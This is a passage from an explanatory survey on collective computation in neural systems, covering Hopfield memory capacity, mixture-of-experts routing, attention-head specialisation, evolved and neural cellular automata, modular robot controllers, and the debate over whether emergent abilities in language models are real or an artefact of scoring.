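Several patterns can share the same weights, but they interfere with one another. Suppose 1,000 neurons store 50 random patterns and the network starts exactly at one of them. That pattern contributes 999 to each neuron's input, in the right direction. The other 49 together add noise with a standard deviation of about 221. A neuron changes wrongly only if this noise exceeds 999 in the wrong direction, which happens about three times in a million.

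With 138 patterns, the standard deviation rises to 370 and about 4 neurons in 1,000 change wrongly at the first step. With 200 patterns, the error rate is still only about 12 in 1,000. But each wrong neuron sends wrong signals to all the others, which can cause more errors. So recall fails abruptly even though the noise grows smoothly.

*Statistical mechanics of neural networks near saturation* (1987), by Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky, calculates where this happens in a very large network. As long as the number of patterns is below about 0.14 N, less than 1.5% of the neurons are wrong after recall. At that threshold, the attractors close to the stored patterns all vanish at once. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) puts the threshold at 0.138 N, or 138 patterns for 1,000 neurons, and mentions the name "blackout catastrophe" for this collapse. The number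 of patterns per neuron is thus a control parameter, and the overlap drops from nearly 1 to 0 at a phase transition.

Hopfield had estimated a capacity of 0.15 N patterns from simulations of 100 neurons. With five patterns stored, the network nearly always recalled them exactly. With 15, about half the patterns led to resting states with fewer than five errors, and the rest led to quite different states. Networks can also come to rest at states that nobody stored. When a network of 30 neurons held five patterns and started from a random state, about 10% of runs ended in a stable state with no obvious meaning.

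Adding patterns beyond the limit makes both old and new ones irretrievable. Hopfield suggested keeping every weight between −3 and +3 and ignoring any change that would take it outside that range. New patterns then gradually overwrite old ones, and the network can still recall recent patterns. The memory also tolerates crude weights. When Hopfield kept only the sign of each weight, a network of 100 neurons made about as many errors with nine patterns as the original made with 12. Hopfield was looking for this kind of insensitivity to detail. His analogy was sound waves, which need molecules to collide but barely depend on the exact force between them.

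The blackout is also not complete. Clark (2025), in *Transient dynamics of associative memory models*, studied how networks of neurons with a continuous range of activity change over time, not only where they come to rest. Above the limit, a network that starts near a stored pattern can move very close to it and linger before drifting away, because the energy still changes slowly there. The accuracy of this temporary recall declines gradually as the number of patterns grows. Using such a memory would require reading the network's state before it drifts away.

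Hopfield shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' announcement, *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024), credits Hinton with a method that can find properties in data by itself.

### Networks that repel one another

A single Hopfield network can settle into a mixture of its stored patterns instead of recalling one of them. Suppose the network stores three random patterns, and each neuron is given the state it has in at least two of them. This mixture agrees with each pattern at three-quarters of the neurons, which is an overlap of 0.5. The three patterns therefore contribute equally to each neuron's input, and the total has the same sign as the majority. The mixture reproduces itself, just as a stored memory would.

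Agliari, Alessandrelli and colleagues (2025), in *Networks of Hebbian networks*, coupled several Hopfield networks so that they could split such a mixture into its parts. All the networks store the same patterns. Within a network the neurons interact as usual, with strength 1, but between networks the interaction is reversed and has strength λ. In network a, the pull of a pattern is

(overlap of a with the pattern) − λ × (sum of the other networks' overlaps with it).

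A network is therefore drawn to patterns that it resembles and repelled from patterns that the others resemble.

Three networks start in the same mixture. With λ = 0.2, each pattern pulls on each network with strength 0.5 − 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.3. The pulls are equal and positive, so the mixture is still stable, and the networks need random noise to escape it. If noise moves network 1 slightly towards pattern A, its attraction to A increases and the other two networks' attraction to A decreases. This positive feedback can continue until each network displays a different pattern.

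The noise can remove the mixture and leave the separated patterns in place because the mixture is weaker. In the mixture, a neuron for which the three patterns disagree receives an input of only 0.3. After separation, the network's own pattern acts on the neuron with strength 1 and the other two with strength −0.2 each, so the input is at least 0.6.

Agliari and colleagues simulated three networks of 5,000 neurons each that stored 50 patterns, with λ = 0.2 and a weak constant input that favoured the mixture. The networks stayed in the mixture at a noise level of 0.33, separated it at 0.5, and became disordered at 1. Further tests with five patterns used 50 trials at each of many settings. A trial counted as a success only if the networks recovered all three ingredients, with overlaps above 0.95. Nearly every trial succeeded over a range of settings. The method also separated a mixture of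 images of the digits 0, 1 and 2, but images needed more careful tuning than random patterns.

A single network can display only one pattern at a time, so three uncoupled networks are a fairer comparison. If noise sent each of them to one of the three ingredients at random, they would end up with three different ones in 6 cases out of 27, or 22%. The repulsion between the networks raises this to nearly 100%.

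With this coupling, the separated state does not have the lowest energy. A reversed interaction lowers the energy when networks are opposites, so the energy is lower when two networks display pattern A and the third displays A with every neuron reversed. The method also works over a narrower range of settings with five networks and five ingredients. Agliari and colleagues found that a different coupling, which raises the energy as much for an opposite as for a copy, makes separation more reliable and allows it even with very little noise.

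The number of patterns must also be small compared with the number of neurons. A follow-up paper, *Dense auto-hetero associative memories applied to noisy communication channels* (Agliari, Alessandrelli and colleagues, 2026), removes this limit by letting neurons interact in larger groups instead of pairs. The number of patterns can then grow in proportion to the number of neurons in each network, but the networks need many more weights. For 1,000 neurons, interactions between pairs take a million weights, while interactions in groups of four take a trillion. Clark makes a similar point about single networks of this kind, which are equivalent to networks with ordinary pairwise connections and one extra unit for every stored pattern. If those units are counted too, the number of patterns grows only in proportion to the total number of units.

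### Experts and a router

The networks in Agliari's system divide up a mixture with fixed weights, but modules can also divide up work while they learn. A module is a part of a neural network, or a small separate network, that does a distinguishable job and can be combined with others. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, popularised a similar picture of the mind in *The Society of Mind* (1986). In one of his examples, an agent called Builder makes a tower of blocks by calling on simpler agents that find a block, pick it up and put it in place, though none of these simpler agents can build a tower by itself. *The Generalist Brain Module* (Kvalsund and Lepperød, 2025) places the book among several works of the 1980s that treated minds as collections of specialists.

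Minsky did not supply a rule by which the specialists could arise from training. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton did so in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991). Their system has several small networks, called experts, and a further network, now usually called a router, that gives each expert a probability pᵢ for each input. If expert i's answer has a squared error of eᵢ, its share of the learning from that example is

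rᵢ = pᵢe^(−eᵢ/2) / Σ pⱼe^(−eⱼ/2).

An expert with a smaller error therefore learns more from the example, and the router moves its probabilities towards these shares.

Suppose two experts start with probabilities of 0.5 each, and by luck their squared errors on some input are 1 and 2. The first expert gets 62% of the learning and the second 38%. If the router's probability for the first expert then rises to 0.62 and the errors fall to 0.6 and 1.8, the first expert gets 75% of the learning from the next such input. The same kind of feedback sends most ants down one branch of a bridge. If different experts gain early leads on different inputs, they specialise. If one expert leads on everything, the router sends it everything and the others learn almost nothing. Engineers call this collapse.

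Many large language models now contain such layers. These models process text as tokens (words or parts of words), and the router in each layer picks a few experts for each token. Only the chosen experts run, so a model can have far more parameters than it uses at any one time. But an expert that the router never picks cannot improve, which makes collapse more likely.

Designers prevent collapse by adding negative feedback. William Fedus, Barret Zoph and Noam Shazeer's Switch Transformer, from 2021, adds a small multiple of

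B = n Σ fᵢPᵢ

to the error that training tries to reduce. Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. With eight experts, B is 1 if they share the tokens evenly, 4 if two of them take half each, and 8 if one takes everything. Raising the probability of a busy expert costs more than raising that of an idle one, so training pushes the router towards the idle ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a more direct method in its V3 model of 2024. It adds a bonus to each expert's score when the router chooses, then lowers the bonus for overloaded experts and raises it for idle ones.

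Balancing the load across experts does not by itself make them specialise. A router that assigned tokens at random would balance the load, but nothing would make its experts differ. A strong balancing term can also reduce specialisation, for example by sending computer code to an expert that is better at French because the code expert already has its share of tokens.

The name "expert" also suggests a division by subject that models do not always develop. The French company Mistral reported in 2024 that its Mixtral model, with eight experts in each layer, used them in similar proportions for biology, philosophy and most other subjects. The choice of expert depended more on the form of the text, such as the indentation in a computer program. Zunhai Su and colleagues reported in 2025 that removing just three of the 6,144 experts in a Qwen model made its output repetitive and uninformative.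 The model therefore depends heavily on those three, but the result does not identify a subject in which they specialise.

### What individual nodes do

Networks without a router can also divide up their work. *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) used an algorithm to find the nodes that carry information about each digit in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Removing the nodes for one digit destroyed the network's accuracy on that digit, which shows that the network needed them to recognise it. However, the paper concludes that the network did not seem to be modular, so nodes can be necessary for a digit without forming a separate module for it.

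The attention head is a natural candidate for a module in language models. It determines which other tokens to draw information from when processing a given token, and each layer has several heads working in parallel. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) describes training small versions of BERT, a model that learns by predicting hidden words, on different amounts of text. Heads came to specialise in different grammatical relations as the model's error dropped sharply. The paper examines whether the amount of training data is the control parameter of a true phase transition, using a simplified task in which heads must find one informative token among many uninformative ones.

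Ido Kanter, a physicist at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, makes a broader claim about specialisation in *More is different in AI* (*Physica A*, 2026). He argues that one spin in an ordered magnet already reveals the state of the whole, so more is "the same" in physics, whereas a single node in a trained network carries some information about the task, and more nodes carry more because they cooperate. Bar-Ilan University presented the claim as a twist on Anderson's "more is different", with the roles of AI and physics reversed.

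Kanter's group reported detailed measurements in another paper from the same year, *Single-Nodal Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in NLP Models* (Rosner, Gross and colleagues, 2026). They trained a six-layer BERT model on 90,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. Each layer had 12 attention heads with 64 output nodes each. They trained a classifier to predict hidden tokens from all 768 outputs of the last layer's heads, then silenced all the outputs except those of selected heads or nodes.

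| Heads left on | Different tokens predicted correctly at least once | Average accuracy on those tokens | Average accuracy on all 28,273 tokens in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,507 | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 9,867 | 9.3% | 3% |
| 4 | 18,061 | 20.9% | 13% |
| 12 | 23,188 | 36.5% | 30% |

The last column follows from the two before it. If the heads' separate contributions added up, 12 heads would reach about 6% instead of 30%. Rosner and colleagues attribute the difference to cooperation.

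Components can together exceed the sum of their separate abilities even when they don't influence one another. For example, suppose 12 independent sources each score 30,522 possible answers, the number of tokens in BERT's vocabulary, and each scores the right answer on average 1.2 standard deviations above the rest. If the scores follow a bell curve, one source alone picks the right answer about 0.24% of the time, because some wrong answer nearly always scores higher by chance. Adding up all 12 scores raises the advantage to 4.2 standard deviations, and the right answer then wins about half the time. This aggregation improves accuracy far more than twelvefold.

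The heads in the last layer work in parallel, so none receives another's output. The classifier also learned to use all 768 outputs together, so silencing most of them may understate what one head could achieve with its own classifier. The figures therefore show that the heads are much more useful together, but not that they interact while the model is running. Testing whether the heads carry information that exists only in their combination requires a different kind of measurement.

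There is better evidence that heads interact during training. If all the heads in a layer start with identical weights and training involves no randomness, they receive identical corrections and stay identical. Rosner and colleagues point out that the layer then effectively has only one head and learns almost nothing. Small random differences at the start let the heads develop different abilities, and each head's corrections depend on what the others already contribute. This resembles the magnet's broken symmetry in that nothing in the training procedure assigns particular tokens to particular heads.

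The resulting division of labour is loose. Used one at a time, the 12 heads could predict 13,243 different tokens in total. Each head could predict 3,507 on average, so about three heads could each predict a typical token in this group. A random selection of 64 nodes from all 12 heads also did about as well as the 64 nodes of a single head, so by this measure a head is not a distinct module.

A single node can do even less. With all the other nodes switched off, one node could predict about four different tokens. When the hidden token was one of these, the node was right about 40% of the time, compared with the 27% expected from random guessing among them. But it gave one of these four answers to almost every question, and only about 3% of those answers were correct. Rosner and colleagues found similar results on a second task with 64 possible labels, where one node could recognise four or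 five. They caution that they tested one architecture, a small training set and one classification task.

The contrast with physics is also less clear than the paper's title suggests. A Hopfield network's energy has the same form as an Ising magnet's, but the state of one neuron is little help in identifying which pattern the network has recalled. With 138 random patterns, knowing one neuron's state rules out about half of them, and it takes seven or eight neurons to narrow the list to one. More neurons therefore carry more information in this physical model too. Anderson's argument did not depend on how much can be learned from a single part.

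### One module, many copies

Identical modules can take on different roles if they receive different inputs. Kvalsund and Lepperød review systems that repeat a single module many times. In some, the copies share only a design, and each learns its own weights. In others, they also share weights, so training one copy trains them all. With shared weights, ten modules of 1,000 weights each need only 1,000 weights in total instead of 10,000.

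The inspiration came from the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who proposed in the 1970s that the neocortex, the outer part of the mammalian brain, consists of many copies of one small column of neurons, and that a column's function depends on its connections. Biologists still dispute how alike the columns are, and some have argued that the column serves no particular purpose. The engineering idea of a repeated module does not depend on how this dispute is resolved.

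A shared module must work in every position, so training tends to make it a generalist. Kvalsund and Lepperød describe systems in which each copy takes on a role according to its inputs and can change roles when the copies are rearranged. Because the module learns to work alongside copies of itself, the system may also keep working when copies are added or lost after training. An expert in a mixture, by contrast, has its speciality stored in its weights, so other experts may be unable to replace it.

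Kvalsund and Lepperød acknowledge that the evidence for these advantages is mostly experimental and that there is still no theory. Copies that share weights will also always do the same thing if they have the same inputs and internal state, so the designer has to make sure that they see different parts of the problem.

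## Learned local rules: from evolved automata to modular bodies

All the cells in a cellular automaton follow the same rule, much as copies of a module can share the same weights. Conway wrote his rule by hand, but researchers can also specify what the cells should achieve together and have a program search for a rule that does it.

### Deciding a majority

In the 1990s Melanie Mitchell, James Crutchfield and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico studied a task for a ring of cells in which every cell must end up as 1 if the ring starts with more 1s than 0s, and as 0 if it starts with more 0s. An ordinary computer could do this easily by counting, but each cell holds only one binary digit, which is too little to store a count. Its next state depends only on its own state and those of the three neighbours on each side.

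The obvious rule, in which each cell takes the majority value of those seven, fails. Mitchell, Crutchfield and Das (1996) show why in *Evolving Cellular Automata with Genetic Algorithms*. The ring soon divides into blocks of 1s and blocks of 0s, and then nothing changes. The last cell in a block of 1s has four 1s in its neighbourhood, counting itself, and three 0s, so it stays 1. The 0 next to it stays 0 for the same reason.

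A rule is a table with an entry for each of the 2⁷ = 128 possible neighbourhoods, so there are 2¹²⁸ rules, about 3 × 10³⁸. Mitchell and colleagues searched them with a genetic algorithm, which works much like EvoStick's search for robot controllers. The algorithm starts with 100 random tables, scores each by how many of 100 random rings of 149 cells it classifies correctly, and keeps the best 20. It then makes 80 new tables by joining the first part of one kept table to the last part of another and changing about two entries in each result. It repeats this with new rings for 100 generations.

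Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das report 300 runs of this search in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*. They then tested the winners on 10,000 rings filled by fair coin tosses. These are the hardest cases because about two-thirds of them have between 69 and 80 ones.

| Rule | Runs that produced this type | Accuracy, 149 cells | Accuracy, 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
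| Gives the same answer almost every time | 11 | 50% | 50% |
| Expands any large block of one state | 280 | 64–66% | 50% |
| Compares regions | 9 | 77–78% | 64–73% |
| Hand-made rule of 1978 | – | 82% | 76% |
| Later rule, evolved against harder and harder rings | – | 86% | 80% |

The figures for the first three types come from two examples of each. One block-expanding rule turns every cell to 1 unless it finds about eight 0s in a row, in which case it spreads 0s round the whole ring. In a 149-cell ring with each cell set by a fair coin toss, such a run appears about a quarter of the time, and more often when 0s are in the majority, so it helps identify the majority. In a 999-cell ring it appears about 86% of the time whichever state is ahead, which makes it nearly useless for this purpose. The search mostly stopped at block expansion because it scored rules on rings ranging from all 0s to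 all 1s. Most of these were easy, and block expansion got about 90% of them right.

### Boundaries that do the comparing

The nine more successful runs produced rules that compare regions much wider than a neighbourhood. Within a few steps, places with mostly 1s or mostly 0s become solid blocks of the majority value. Under the best rule, a border with 1s on its left and 0s on its right stays where it is. If the 0s are on the left and the 1s on the right, a checkerboard of alternating 0s and 1s forms at the border, and each edge of the checkerboard moves outwards by one cell per step.

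Suppose the ring has settled into one block of 60 0s and one block of 89 1s. One edge of the checkerboard advances through the 0s and the other through the 1s. After about 60 steps the first edge hits the stationary border, and the block of 0s is gone. The collision creates a new boundary that moves at three cells per step, with 1s behind it and the checkerboard in front. The checkerboard's other edge is then 120 cells ahead and still moving at one cell per step, so the new boundary catches it after another 60 steps, and the ring is all 1s. The smaller block disappears because the edge that crosses it has a shorter distance to travel.

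Crutchfield and colleagues checked this explanation by simulating the boundaries alone. Their model starts with boundaries in the proportions that the automaton produces after its first few steps, moves them at fixed speeds and looks up the result of each collision in a short table. For the best rule, the model's accuracy was 77.5%, the same as the automaton's. For five of that rule's ancestors, the model's figures were zero to six percentage points too high. The boundaries therefore nearly follow a law of their own, as Carroll and Parola's test requires, and that law is much easier to understand than the rule's list of 128 entries.

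The model also helps to explain the mistakes. In one ring with 48% 1s, the opening steps produced blocks of 1s totalling 65 cells and blocks of 0s totalling 44. The boundaries then compared these totals correctly, but the result was wrong because the original ring had more 0s. In other rings, a large region of 0s cuts off small blocks of 1s one at a time, even though 1s outnumber 0s overall.

The hand-made rule works in much the same way. Péter Gács, Georgy Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin designed it to study reliable computation, not to perform this task. A cell in state 0 takes the majority of itself and the first and third cells to its left, while a cell in state 1 uses the first and third cells to its right. In *A Genetic Algorithm Discovers Particle-Based Computation in Cellular Automata*, Das, Mitchell and Crutchfield report that it is 81.6% accurate on 149 cells, against 76.9% for the best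 rule in their own set of runs. Hugues Juillé and Jordan Pollack later evolved a rule that beat it, using a search that adapted its test rings to the current rules. Crutchfield and colleagues say that Juillé and Pollack's rule loses accuracy faster than the hand-made one as the ring grows, but both lose 5.9 points between 149 and 999 cells.

### Why no rule is perfect

Mark Land and Richard Belew proved in 1995 that no such rule can classify every ring of every size. Bušić, Fatès and colleagues give a shorter proof in *Density classification on infinite lattices and trees* (2011). They assume that a perfect rule exists, and that in one step it turns some ring of 9 cells with five 1s into a ring with six. A long ring made of 100 copies of those 9 cells followed by 102 0s has 500 1s and 502 0s, so the right answer is 0. After one step, each copy has gained a 1, so the long ring has about 600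 1s, give or take a few cells at the two ends of the repeated part. A perfect rule must classify this new ring as 1, which is the wrong answer for the original ring.

The same argument works for any other ring whose number of 1s changes. A perfect rule could therefore never change the number of 1s, but then it could never turn a mixed ring into all 1s or all 0s. Bušić and colleagues extend the proof to rules with a random element, although other researchers had shown that such rules can be made as close to perfect as one likes.

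The impossibility depends on the exact terms of the task. Henryk Fukś found that two rules used in succession always give the right answer. The cells follow Rule 184, the traffic model, for half as many steps as there are cells, and then each cell adopts the majority state among itself and its two nearest neighbours. But all the cells must change rules at the same moment, which requires a step counter, and the task was meant to be solved without one.

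Suppose that each cell on an infinite grid starts as 1 with probability p. Taking the majority of a cell and its four neighbours fails, because a square of four 1s surrounded by 0s never changes. Bušić and colleagues proved that a lopsided rule works for every p other than ½. Each cell takes the majority of itself, the cell above and the cell to its right. At the top right corner of any finite island, both of those neighbours have the opposite value, so the island wears away from that corner. For an infinite line, they offered only candidate rules and simulations.

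### Growing a picture from one cell

A genetic algorithm uses only each rule's score. If the rule is a neural network and the cells' states are continuous numbers, a program can instead calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the final result, and adjust all the weights at once. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020) used this method to train a rule that grows a picture, such as a lizard, from a single cell.

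Each cell's state consists of 16 numbers. Three give its colour and one its opacity, and the other 12 have no preset meaning, so training can use them for memory and signals. One step goes as follows:

1. For each of the 16 numbers, the cell measures how steeply that number changes from left to right and from top to bottom across the surrounding block of 3 by 3 cells. With its own state, this makes 48 inputs.
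2. A network with 128 hidden units turns the 48 inputs into 16 changes. All the cells share this network, which has about 8,200 weights.
3. Each cell applies its changes with probability one half, so the automaton needs no common clock.
4. If neither the cell nor any of its eight neighbours has an opacity above 0.1, the cell is dead and its state returns to zero.

After dozens of steps, the program compares the colours and opacities with the target picture. The loss is the average squared difference, and the program works backwards through all the steps to find how each weight contributed to it.

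This loss ignores everything that happens after the last training step. When Mordvintsev and colleagues kept running the rule on the grown pictures, some spread out of control and others decayed, though a few were almost stable. To fix this, they kept a pool of earlier results and drew many of the starting points for training from it, so the rule had to preserve a finished picture as well as grow one. Sudhakaran, Najarro and Risi (2022), in *Goal-Guided Neural Cellular Automata*, also use such a pool and add new single cells to every batch, so that the rule is still trained to grow a picture from one cell.

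Automata trained in this way often repaired some damage without being trained to. In a third experiment, Mordvintsev and colleagues erased parts of the pictures during training, and the resulting rules regrew missing parts much better, especially near the centre. The finished picture is then an attractor, like a stored pattern in Hopfield's network. As with the Kilobots, the designers supplied the shape, but these cells have no coordinates or map and follow only a rule for responding to their neighbours.

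Sudhakaran and colleagues steered a picture of a salamander after it had grown by adding a learned signal for a direction, such as "left" or "up", to the hidden numbers of every living cell at each step. The salamander moved as directed for thousands of steps, on a grid three times as wide as the one used in training. When only 75% of the cells updated at each step, it still moved and kept its rough shape. At 25% to 50%, it partly lost its shape and moved only slightly.

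### Patterns that nobody drew

A target picture fixes the result in advance. Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, asked only for something compact that moves. They worked with Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life in which each cell's state changes by an amount that depends on a weighted average of its surroundings. Most parameter settings produce patterns that die out or fill the grid. People had found moving patterns through long manual searches, but many of those patterns broke up when they hit something.

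The new search works through a series of goals, each a position slightly further away than any pattern has reached. For each goal, the program starts from stored parameters that came close and adjusts them until the pattern ends as a disc at that position. It then stores the new parameters and picks another goal. The more distant positions lie among randomly placed obstacles, so the pattern also has to recover from collisions.

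Ten goal-directed runs used about 117,000 simulations and stored 1,600 sets of parameters, of which 486 produced lasting, moving patterns. A random search of 117,000 settings found only 30, so the goal-directed method found about 16 times as many for the same amount of computing. Of the 486 patterns, 261 survived more than 95% of the obstacle tests.

The loss rewarded compactness, speed and survival among fixed obstacles. Without being trained to, the patterns also kept their form when cells updated at random times, when the scale changed, and often when they met one another. Fast-moving obstacles frequently destroyed them. Hamon and colleagues call the patterns agents with a primitive ability to sense and act, but their tests count a pattern as surviving if it remains a single compact object. Survival in this sense is good evidence of self-repair but weaker evidence that the patterns make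 anything like a decision.

### Agreement and takeover

In *Self-classifying MNIST digit CA* (Mordvintsev, Levin and Greydanus, 2020), the cells have to agree on a global property, as in the density task. Here the property is which digit they form. Each cell lies on one pixel of a handwritten digit, and ten of the numbers in its state are scores for the digits 0 to 9. A cell in the middle of a straight stroke could belong to a 1, a 4 or a 7, so it cannot identify the digit until signals arrive from the ends of the stroke. If someone redraws part of the digit, the cells can change their classification.

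The same openness makes the cells easy to mislead. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* (2021), Ettore Randazzo and colleagues replaced a small share of the cells with cells that followed a different rule, trained to make the others output an 8 whatever the digit was. These replacements were enough to change the collective answer, even though the other cells kept their original rule.

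The copying balls show how this can happen even without a trained minority. Let q be 0.1, so that a drawn ball joins the majority of three others nine times out of ten, and start with nearly all the balls on the right. Now fix some of them in the left box. If 5% are fixed, about 15% of all the balls end up on the left, but if 8% are fixed, about 95% do. The threshold is near 7.4%. Above it, the fixed balls and the few strays together form majorities of three often enough for the feedback that produces agreement to move most of the other balls to the left.

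Randazzo and colleagues also took over a growing automaton without replacing any cells. According to Sudhakaran and colleagues, the method left the trained network unchanged and multiplied the cells' states by a learned matrix, which could, for example, change the picture's colour. Automata that regrow after damage can therefore still be vulnerable to interference. Training on pictures with erased cells prepares the rule for missing information, but a hostile cell supplies false information in the form its neighbours normally rely on.

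Cells can also disagree because they use different codes. Singh (2026), in *Communication Heterogeneity and Collective Consensus in Neural Cellular Automata*, returned to the density task with a learned rule on rings of 50 cells. Each cell has one number for its vote and seven hidden ones for coordination. A minority of the cells form a block with a foreign "language". Across the border, a cell receives its neighbour's hidden numbers through the matrix

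T(d) = (1 − d)I + dM,

where I leaves the numbers unchanged, M shuffles them into a fixed new order and d is the linguistic distance. Votes that cross the border also have their sign reversed.

As d rose, the cells took longer to agree and made slightly more mistakes, and the delay grew with the size of the ring. The size of the minority made no clear difference. The two groups rarely settled on opposite answers. A square grid gave similar results, and disagreement lingered at the border of the foreign region.

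The distance d does not isolate misunderstanding as cleanly as Singh intends. Singh points out that a full shuffle preserves the magnitude of messages, but a partial one can shrink it. If M swaps two numbers and d is ½, the message (1, −1) arrives as (0, 0). A rule trained on mixed languages kept its accuracy at every distance, which Singh attributes to experience of diversity. In the main comparison, though, that rule was trained with the same shuffle and range of distances used in the test, so the comparison does not test whether it could cope with a different shuffle.

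### One network for every limb

Modular bodies pose the same coordination problem as cellular automata, with identical limbs in place of cells. Deepak Pathak and colleagues simulated separate limbs that could move, attach to one another and let go in *Learning to Control Self-Assembling Morphologies* (2019). Every limb ran a copy of the same network, and attached limbs could exchange messages. The limbs learned to join into larger bodies that stood up or moved along. They coped better than a single whole-body controller with changes in their surroundings and in the body's structure.

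Wenlong Huang, Igor Mordatch and Pathak applied the idea to ready-made bodies in *One Policy to Control Them All* (2020). Copies of one module control the joints' motors, and each copy reads only the sensors of its own limb. At each moment, messages first pass inwards from the outermost limbs to the torso, and each module combines what it receives with its own readings. Messages then pass back outwards, and each module uses the one it receives to set its motor. Two legs in the same position have the same readings, so they can move differently only if their parent limb sends each a different message.

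A single set of learned weights controlled simulated hoppers, two-legged walkers and four-legged runners, all confined to a vertical plane. It also controlled some bodies that were not used in training, but these were variants of the training bodies with different combinations of limbs. The result therefore shows transfer within a family of bodies and provides little evidence about transfer to a new kind of body.

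*My Body Is a Cage* (2021), by Vitaly Kurin and colleagues, casts doubt on how much the body's layout contributes. They reported that giving such controllers the true map of which limb joins which did not improve performance, while a controller in which every limb exchanges information directly with every other did substantially better. Their explanation is that when limbs can message only their neighbours, a message from one foot to the other has to pass through every limb in between, and each must compress it together with other messages. Restricting communication to neighbours held performance back, but sharing one module among all the limbs still let a single controller handle bodies of different sizes.

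### Sensors in any order

Yujin Tang and David Ha gave up fixed positions altogether in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (2021). An ordinary controller expects each reading in a particular place and fails if someone swaps the wires. Tang and Ha gave each sensor its own copy of one small network, which receives that sensor's reading and the controller's last action. The copy for sensor i produces a message vᵢ and a weight aᵢ, and the rest of the controller receives only the sum

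m = Σ aᵢvᵢ.

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so swapping two sensors leaves m unchanged as long as each copy can identify what its sensor measures. It can do this from how the readings change after each action. In a task where a moving cart must swing a pole upright, for example, the cart's speed responds to a push at once and its position only gradually. Tang and Ha's controller kept the pole up when they shuffled the five readings in the middle of a run. It also worked without further training when they added ten inputs of pure noise.

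After a shuffle, the copies that remember earlier readings need time to identify their new inputs, so the method fails if shuffling is very frequent. The sum is also closer to aggregation than to the exchange between neighbouring cells in an automaton. Each sensor's network receives information about the others only through the last action, which a central controller still selects using input from all of them.

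## Abilities that appear as networks grow

Designers of modular bodies and trained automata usually fix the number of components and then search for a rule. Developers of language models also keep increasing the number of components, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly when they do. The components are artificial neurons, and engineers usually measure a model's size by counting its parameters, the weights between these neurons.

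Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, brought Anderson's phrase "more is different" into this field with a series of essays in early 2022. He used "emergence" for any qualitative change caused by a quantitative increase, and reserved "phase transition" for the sharp ones. In one of his examples, data storage became cheap enough in the 1980s for programs to learn translation from millions of sentences, an idea people had discussed since 1949. He concluded that researchers who forecast AI by extending past trends should expect surprises.

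*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) adapted Steinhardt's definition. It calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. McKenzie notes that the paper received more than 5,500 citations in four years.

The best-known example is three-digit addition by GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that versions with up to about 6 billion parameters were correct at most about 1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. Over the same range, the models' average error in predicting text fell smoothly. Ganguli and colleagues compare this contrast to weather, where a season's average is easier to predict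 than a single day.

Because some abilities appeared suddenly as networks grew, it was hard to tell whether a model failed because of its design or its size. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its design might be to blame. Google's PaLM, a larger model of similar design with 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance.

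### How a metric can produce a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If an answer has ten tokens, each right with probability p independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number right out of 10 | Chance that all 10 are right |
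|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.98 | 9.8 | 0.82 |

For a ten-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.9 adds four correct tokens on average, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.98 adds less than one. But if token errors are independent, the second step adds more fully correct answers than the first. A test that gives no credit for partly correct answers therefore hides most of the early progress.

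The same treatment applies to GPT-3's additions. If an answer has three digits, success rates of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to chances of 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93 for each digit. GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a gap of nearly four doublings in size. The chance per digit rose by about 0.19 for each doubling before that gap and by about 0.13 for each doubling across it, so the improvement did not speed up on this measure. The calculation is rough because it treats errors as independent, whereas a missed carry, for example, can spoil several digits.

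Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored each answer by how many tokens would have to change to make it correct, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the small models were right more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent emergence in image networks by counting a reconstructed picture as a success only if its error was below a cut-off.

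Schaeffer and his colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis, not that language models cannot have such abilities. Schaeffer went further in Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), saying of human-level general AI that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." That does not follow from the results, because a curve can be smooth in hindsight even if no one knew beforehand which quantity to measure or how the curve would continue.

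Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object that counting incorrect tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. If a model answers 2724 when the sum is 9724, only one token may be wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. This is a fair point about what users need, but it does not show that the underlying change was sudden. They also cite a jump in French–English translation under BLEU, a score that gives partial credit. That example is weak too, since Schaeffer and colleagues show that BLEU can turn small changes in error rate into large changes in score.

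### Jumps that survive the reply

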